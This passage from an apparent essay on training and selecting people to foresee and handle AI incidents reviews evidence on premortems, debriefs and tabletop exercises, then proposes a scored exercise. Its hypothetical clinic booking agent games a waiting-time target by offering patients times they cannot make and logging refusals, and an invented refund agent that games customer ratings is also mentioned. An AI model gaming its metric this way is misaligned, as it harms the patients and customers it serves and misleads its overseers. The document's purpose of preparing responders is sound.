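In the final year, forecasts were more accurate when forecasters reported using a base rate. Advice to use one is hard to apply to a new category of hazard, which has no base rate of its own. The engineer at the invented shop could have asked how often models trained on ratings had gamed them, but she would first have had to think of gaming. Still, the training takes only an hour, so it is practical to give it to everybody.

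Employers can also select people who already forecast well. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) studied predictions about 100 social science projects and found that people who were accurate about one study tended to be accurate about others. Expertise in a field did not improve accuracy, and more confident forecasters were less accurate, so sounding confident in an interview is a poor reason to hire someone. However, these forecasters, too, were answering questions that other people had thought of.

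Training may also help professional risk analysts. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, by Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, reports an experiment with most of the national risk analysts in one European country. Their counterparts in Britain planned for the wrong pandemic, so they are a much more relevant group than students. Lower confirmation bias should make analysts readier to doubt a favourite scenario, though it won't necessarily help them think of a better one.

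The premortem is meant to help people think of dangers. A leader tells the team to imagine that its project has failed spectacularly. Team members privately write down reasons for the failure and take turns reading them out, and the manager uses the list to improve the plan. At the shop, the leader might have asked the team in March to imagine that it was December and the refund agent had lost £50,000.

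Gary Klein, who popularised the method, wrote in 2007 that this kind of imagining makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. Collins points out in *The premortem* that, in the 1989 experiment behind the figure, the researchers only counted the reasons people gave and didn't check whether they were any good.

Gallop and Bischoff (2016) later checked this in an experiment. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave them a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The teams had 45 minutes to list risks, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel that didn't know which method each team had used judged that the premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. The premortem teams were also better at finding risks that people had missed in the real project.

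This is close to a direct test of hazard foresight, because the teams' answers could be checked against what actually happened. However, 101 people make only about 20 teams, or roughly ten for each method. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's thesis on this work, reports that the premortem did better in three of the hypothesis tests, which suggests that it didn't do better in all of them.

*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports less encouraging findings from four studies with 2,345 participants, whose tasks included predicting basketball results and trying to meet a health goal. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but also made people more likely to blame the imagined failure on things like luck or the weather. People who did a premortem did no more than other participants to improve their results. They were working alone, while Klein designed the method for teams that can change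 a plan. The finding still matters for the shop, because in March nobody there acted on a danger someone had named.

Premortems may also help during the event itself. Fifty-two army cadets, working in teams, completed six timed field exercises, half of them after a premortem and half after a standard military review of the plan. After a premortem, they committed fewer fouls and fixated less, without taking longer. The study is small, but it is one of the few in which researchers trained people in something like foresight and then watched them perform.

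Evidence about red teams is weaker. Hallett wanted red teams of outsiders to challenge Britain's emergency plans, while in AI a red team usually attacks a system to find its weaknesses. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked specifications for top-tier red-teaming as the second most cost-effective priority in AI security, and incident playbooks as the third. These rankings are opinions about value, not measured effects, and the paper discloses that several of its authors work for a company that sells red-teaming.

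A company could test how thoroughly its own red teams find flaws by having two of them examine the same system separately. If one finds 20 flaws, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The estimate will be too low if the two teams think alike, because both will miss the same flaws.

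### Training for incidents

Neil Hintze, a battalion chief in the New York City Fire Department, wanted to prepare officers for events they might never have seen, such as earthquakes and terrorist attacks. In his method, now called ShadowBox, trainees read a scenario that stops at several decision points. At each one they rank a few actions, goals or cues to watch, and write down their reasons. They then see how a panel of experts ranked the same options and why. If the experts disagreed, the trainees also see the minority view.

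Hintze tested this on 29 newly promoted fire officers, who worked through four scenarios in a day. On the last scenario, the 14 who had seen the experts' answers scored 86.9 for agreement with the panel, and the other 15 scored 73.6. Klein and Borders (2016), in *The ShadowBox Approach to Cognitive Skills Training*, tried the method with no instructor to teach troops to deal with civilians without antagonising them. Three hours of training on paper improved the scores of 59 Marines by 28% compared with a control group. One hour on a tablet improved the scores of 30 soldiers by 21%.

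These are large gains for a few hours' work, but Klein and Borders have a commercial interest in the method, and agreeing with experts on paper doesn't guarantee doing well at a fire. Listing the options is also a problem for AI incidents, because a trainee who sees "the agent has learned to please customers" among four explanations doesn't have to think of it. The experts on the panel may also be wrong if the incident is of a new kind.

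Structured reviews after an event, called debriefs or after-action reviews, have the best evidence of any method here. A 2013 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 samples, covering 2,136 people, and found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average, or 0.67 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an average person who has had debriefs would do better than about 75% of people who haven't. The effect was similar in simulations and real work, and for teams and individuals. However, nearly all the studies were published, and journals tend to prefer positive results.

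Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debrief only if the participants did some of the analysis themselves, discussed specific events, drew on more than one source of information and aimed to learn rather than to judge anyone. A manager lecturing on-call staff about last night's mistakes would not meet this definition. Interactive training is also likely to improve teamwork more than lectures do, according to APS's *How To Build A Better Team*.

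To limit hindsight bias, the facilitator should start from what people wrote at the time. At the shop, the facilitator would ask why the lookup bug seemed convincing at noon, before anyone mentioned the forty refunds.

### Do exercises train judgement or procedure?

Cybersecurity teams already practise with tabletop exercises, in which a small group works through an invented incident by talking or typing while organisers feed it new information. In many of these exercises, the organisers tell participants what kind of incident they face. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) lists typical aims, such as practising the response to a phishing incident, a lost mobile device or a breach of personal data. In *Assessment in Team Problem-Solving Exercises in Computing Education* (2026), the organisers deliberately gave little guidance, to imitate the uncertainty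 of a real incident. But their example of the opening briefing is "Your organization is experiencing phishing attacks." Teams given this briefing have to decide how to respond without first having to identify the attack.

Scoring can have the same effect. Borchers, Švábenský and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises*, analysed the emails and logged actions of 23 teams (76 learners) in 90-minute exercises. Success meant completing up to 18 milestones in a fixed order, such as blocking a suspicious address. A statistical model that used both emails and logs could distinguish a completed milestone from an uncompleted one about 80% of the time. This could help an instructor notice a struggling team, but the model predicts progress along a path the organisers set. A team would get no credit for realising early that the incident was something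 else.

*AgentBnB* (2025), which presents a cybersecurity exercise supported by a language model, lists common weaknesses of tabletop exercises, including predictable scripts and lessons that organisations rarely keep.

A French project that tried to avoid fixed scripts ran 28 exercises for small towns, hospitals, fire services and companies (Parenthoën, Castillo and colleagues, 2026, *Building Resilience in Immature Organisations Against Cyber Crises Through Immersive Training*). In the full-day version, technical staff worked on a simulated computer network while a separate group of managers handled the consequences, and the two groups had to keep each other informed. The organisers measured performance during the exercise and adjusted events to match. They could give a lost team a hint or overload a comfortable one with distractions.

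Giving some teams hints and others distractions is probably good teaching, but it makes a poor test because the teams don't face the same incident. Having two groups lets people practise escalation. Parenthoën and colleagues also found that half a day was much too short.

Cybersecurity exercises also usually assume an attacker. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 did not involve one. The figure predates today's agents, but it suggests that staff who train only on attacks will learn to look for an attacker when most incidents don't have one.

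### Do exercise scores predict real performance?

The best evidence comes from medicine, where senior staff can watch the same person in a simulator and on a ward. *Simulation versus real-world performance* (Weersink, Hall and colleagues, 2019) compared trainee emergency doctors' scores in simulated resuscitations with their scores in a real emergency department. The correlation was 0.63, but with only 17 doctors, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.85.

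The correlation may also be overstated. The doctors ranged from first-year to fifth-year trainees, and experience probably improves both scores, so the correlation among equally experienced doctors could be lower. On the other hand, the trainees had a say in which real cases were assessed, and these varied from strokes to cardiac arrests. This would add noise and hide some of the true relationship.

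*Simulation-based clinical assessment identifies threshold competence to practise physiotherapy in Australia* found a similar pattern among Australian physiotherapists. The correlation between simulated and real assessments was 0.51, and candidates who passed the simulation had nearly eight times the odds of passing with real patients. If a candidate who failed the simulation had a 50% chance of passing the real assessment, a similar candidate who passed the simulation would have about an 89% chance. The margin of error is wide, from less than three times the odds to about 24 times.

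These results support using realistic simulations, alongside other evidence, to choose responders. They don't show that simulation training saves patients. *The Role of High-Fidelity Team-Based Simulation in Acute Care Settings*, a systematic review, found only four studies that tried to measure whether it does, and *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education* describes the evidence on deaths and serious complications as still limited. Resuscitation is also a familiar emergency, so treating a simulated cardiac arrest well is little evidence of how a doctor would handle a new disease.

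### AI exercises in 2025 and 2026

Governments and research groups have begun to rehearse AI emergencies. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. In the second half, a rival model with the same abilities appeared. Anyone could download it, so the government lost the leverage it had over FlowGPT's developer.

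The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, which would shorten such debates. But these debates also reveal more about incident judgement than any other part of an exercise. The organisers could have asked each official to write down a diagnosis every ten minutes, then recorded who first saw that the second model had made the original plan useless.

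Other exercises had similar aims. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in RAND's "Robot Insurgency" exercises wanted faster analysis of AI and cyber threats, tougher infrastructure and a detailed plan made in advance. The scenario in IST's *Responding to the Unknown* began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company, and later added signs of foreign interference. Brennen describes a 60-minute role-play in which a data scientist finds bias in a tool being used to decide whether a politically explosive video is fake. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two earlier American exercises meant to improve information sharing and inform a playbook.

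The organisers have mostly reported lessons and priorities, not how well anybody judged the situation. That is understandable, since few senior officials would volunteer to have their judgement tested, but it means these exercises can't help much with deciding whom to put on call.

### An exercise that scores both tasks

A company could test the two kinds of judgement separately in about two days. On the first day, participants work alone on foresight. They receive the design documents for six retired AI systems whose later problems the organisers know but never published. For each system, they list up to five ways it could cause harm, with the mechanism, and seal the list. The limit of five stops them from listing everything. They then see 20 possible hazards, some of which occurred, and give each a probability. The score for the lists measures whether they can think of a hazard, and the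 score for the probabilities measures whether they can tell a serious one from a distraction.

On the second day they handle six simulated incidents, one at a time. In one of them, an AI agent books appointments for a group of clinics, and its developers trained it to keep average waiting times short. The incident has two versions with the same beginning:

| Minute | Version A: routine fault | Version B: unfamiliar category |
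|---|---|---|
| 0 | Patients complain that their bookings have vanished, a day after a calendar update | The same |
| 10 | The calendar's supplier confirms a bug that loses some bookings | The same |
| 20 | Complaints dip at lunchtime, whether or not anyone reverses the update | The same |
| 30 | Most of the lost bookings are for patients with accents in their names | Most of the lost bookings are for patients who are hard to fit in |
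| 40 | The logs show failed attempts to save | The logs show the agent offering times these patients had said they couldn't make, then recording a refusal |
| 50 | Clinics without the update have no problem | Clinics without the update have the same problem |

In version B, the agent has learned to shorten its waiting list by getting rid of difficult patients. Nobody could know this before minute 30, so a participant who announces it at minute 5 is guessing. The exercise includes the lunchtime dip to make a wrong diagnosis look correct, as real events sometimes do.

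Every ten minutes, participants write down their possible explanations with a probability for each, and what evidence would change their mind. *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes a similar record for exercises on propaganda campaigns. Participants can also ask for logs, phone colleagues played by the organisers, and stop the agent. Scorers who don't know the first day's results then note four times for each person:

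- when the calendar bug stopped being their leading explanation;
- when they first named something close to the true cause;
- when they told someone who could help, and whom;
- when they stopped the bookings.

Scorers should grade action and diagnosis separately. Someone who stops the agent at minute 15 without knowing the cause has acted well but hasn't diagnosed the problem, and averaging the two scores would hide this.

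The scoring should penalise false alarms, or whoever always suspects the AI will win. Suppose two of the six incidents are unfamiliar, like version B, and four are routine, like version A. Participants get two points for each unfamiliar incident they recognise and one for each routine fault they treat as routine. Someone who treats every incident as unfamiliar scores four, as does someone who treats every incident as routine. A perfect score is eight. The organisers should vary the mix and keep it secret, because participants who know that two incidents are unfamiliar will look for them.

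Even so, real responders meet far fewer strange incidents than one in three, and people in an exercise expect a trick where at work they would expect a bug. A company could check how much this matters by running an occasional unannounced drill during an ordinary on-call week, as long as the drill can't affect real customers and somebody can end it at once if a real alert arrives.

Selection and training should also take place in separate sessions. People who know that their answers affect their job will defend them, but a good debrief requires people to question their own answers.

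### Testing the skill explanation

Running the same exercise with enough people could show whether the two tasks need different abilities. A score on a single incident is weak evidence of anyone's ability, because the participant may have seen a similar one. If people's scores on any two incidents correlate at only 0.25, the reliability of a total over k incidents is 0.25k ÷ (1 + 0.25(k − 1)), which gives 0.67 for six incidents and 0.8 for twelve. The same applies to foresight tasks.

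With twelve tasks of each kind, people's scores on the two kinds would correlate at about 0.8 if both depended on a single ability, and at about 0.64 if they depended on two abilities that correlate at 0.8. A study of 200 people could tell these apart, because 95% of such studies would find a correlation between 0.74 and 0.85 in the first case and between 0.55 and 0.72 in the second.

If each foresight task and each incident takes an hour, each participant needs 24 hours and the whole study needs 4,800 hours, or nearly three years of one person's working time. Writing the scenarios and playing the colleagues would take additional time. No single company is likely to pay for the study, but several could share the cost, and language models could play some of the colleagues.

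Study participants should come from both inside and outside AI companies, because hiring can make two unrelated skills appear negatively correlated among employees. Participants should also take a general reasoning test, so that the researchers can account for the effect of reasoning ability on both their foresight and incident management scores.

A correlation measured at one time can't separate talent from experience, so the study needs a second stage. Half the participants, chosen at random, would spend six months on call while the other half analysed future hazards. The groups would then swap, and everyone would do new tasks after each period. The results would support the skill explanation if gaps lasted through both periods, and the setting explanation if they closed.

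The researchers could test the organisation explanation in the same incidents by changing what participants know and are allowed to do. Some would receive a colleague's old memo about the hazard, and some would have the authority to stop the agent without asking permission. If the memo and the authority affected the results more than the choice of participants did, companies could do much less recruiting.

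Finally, the scores would have to predict performance outside the exercise. Serious incidents are too rare to test this, but ordinary alerts are common. For a year after the study, reviewers who hadn't seen the scores could read the chat logs from participants' shifts and rate how quickly each person dropped a wrong diagnosis.
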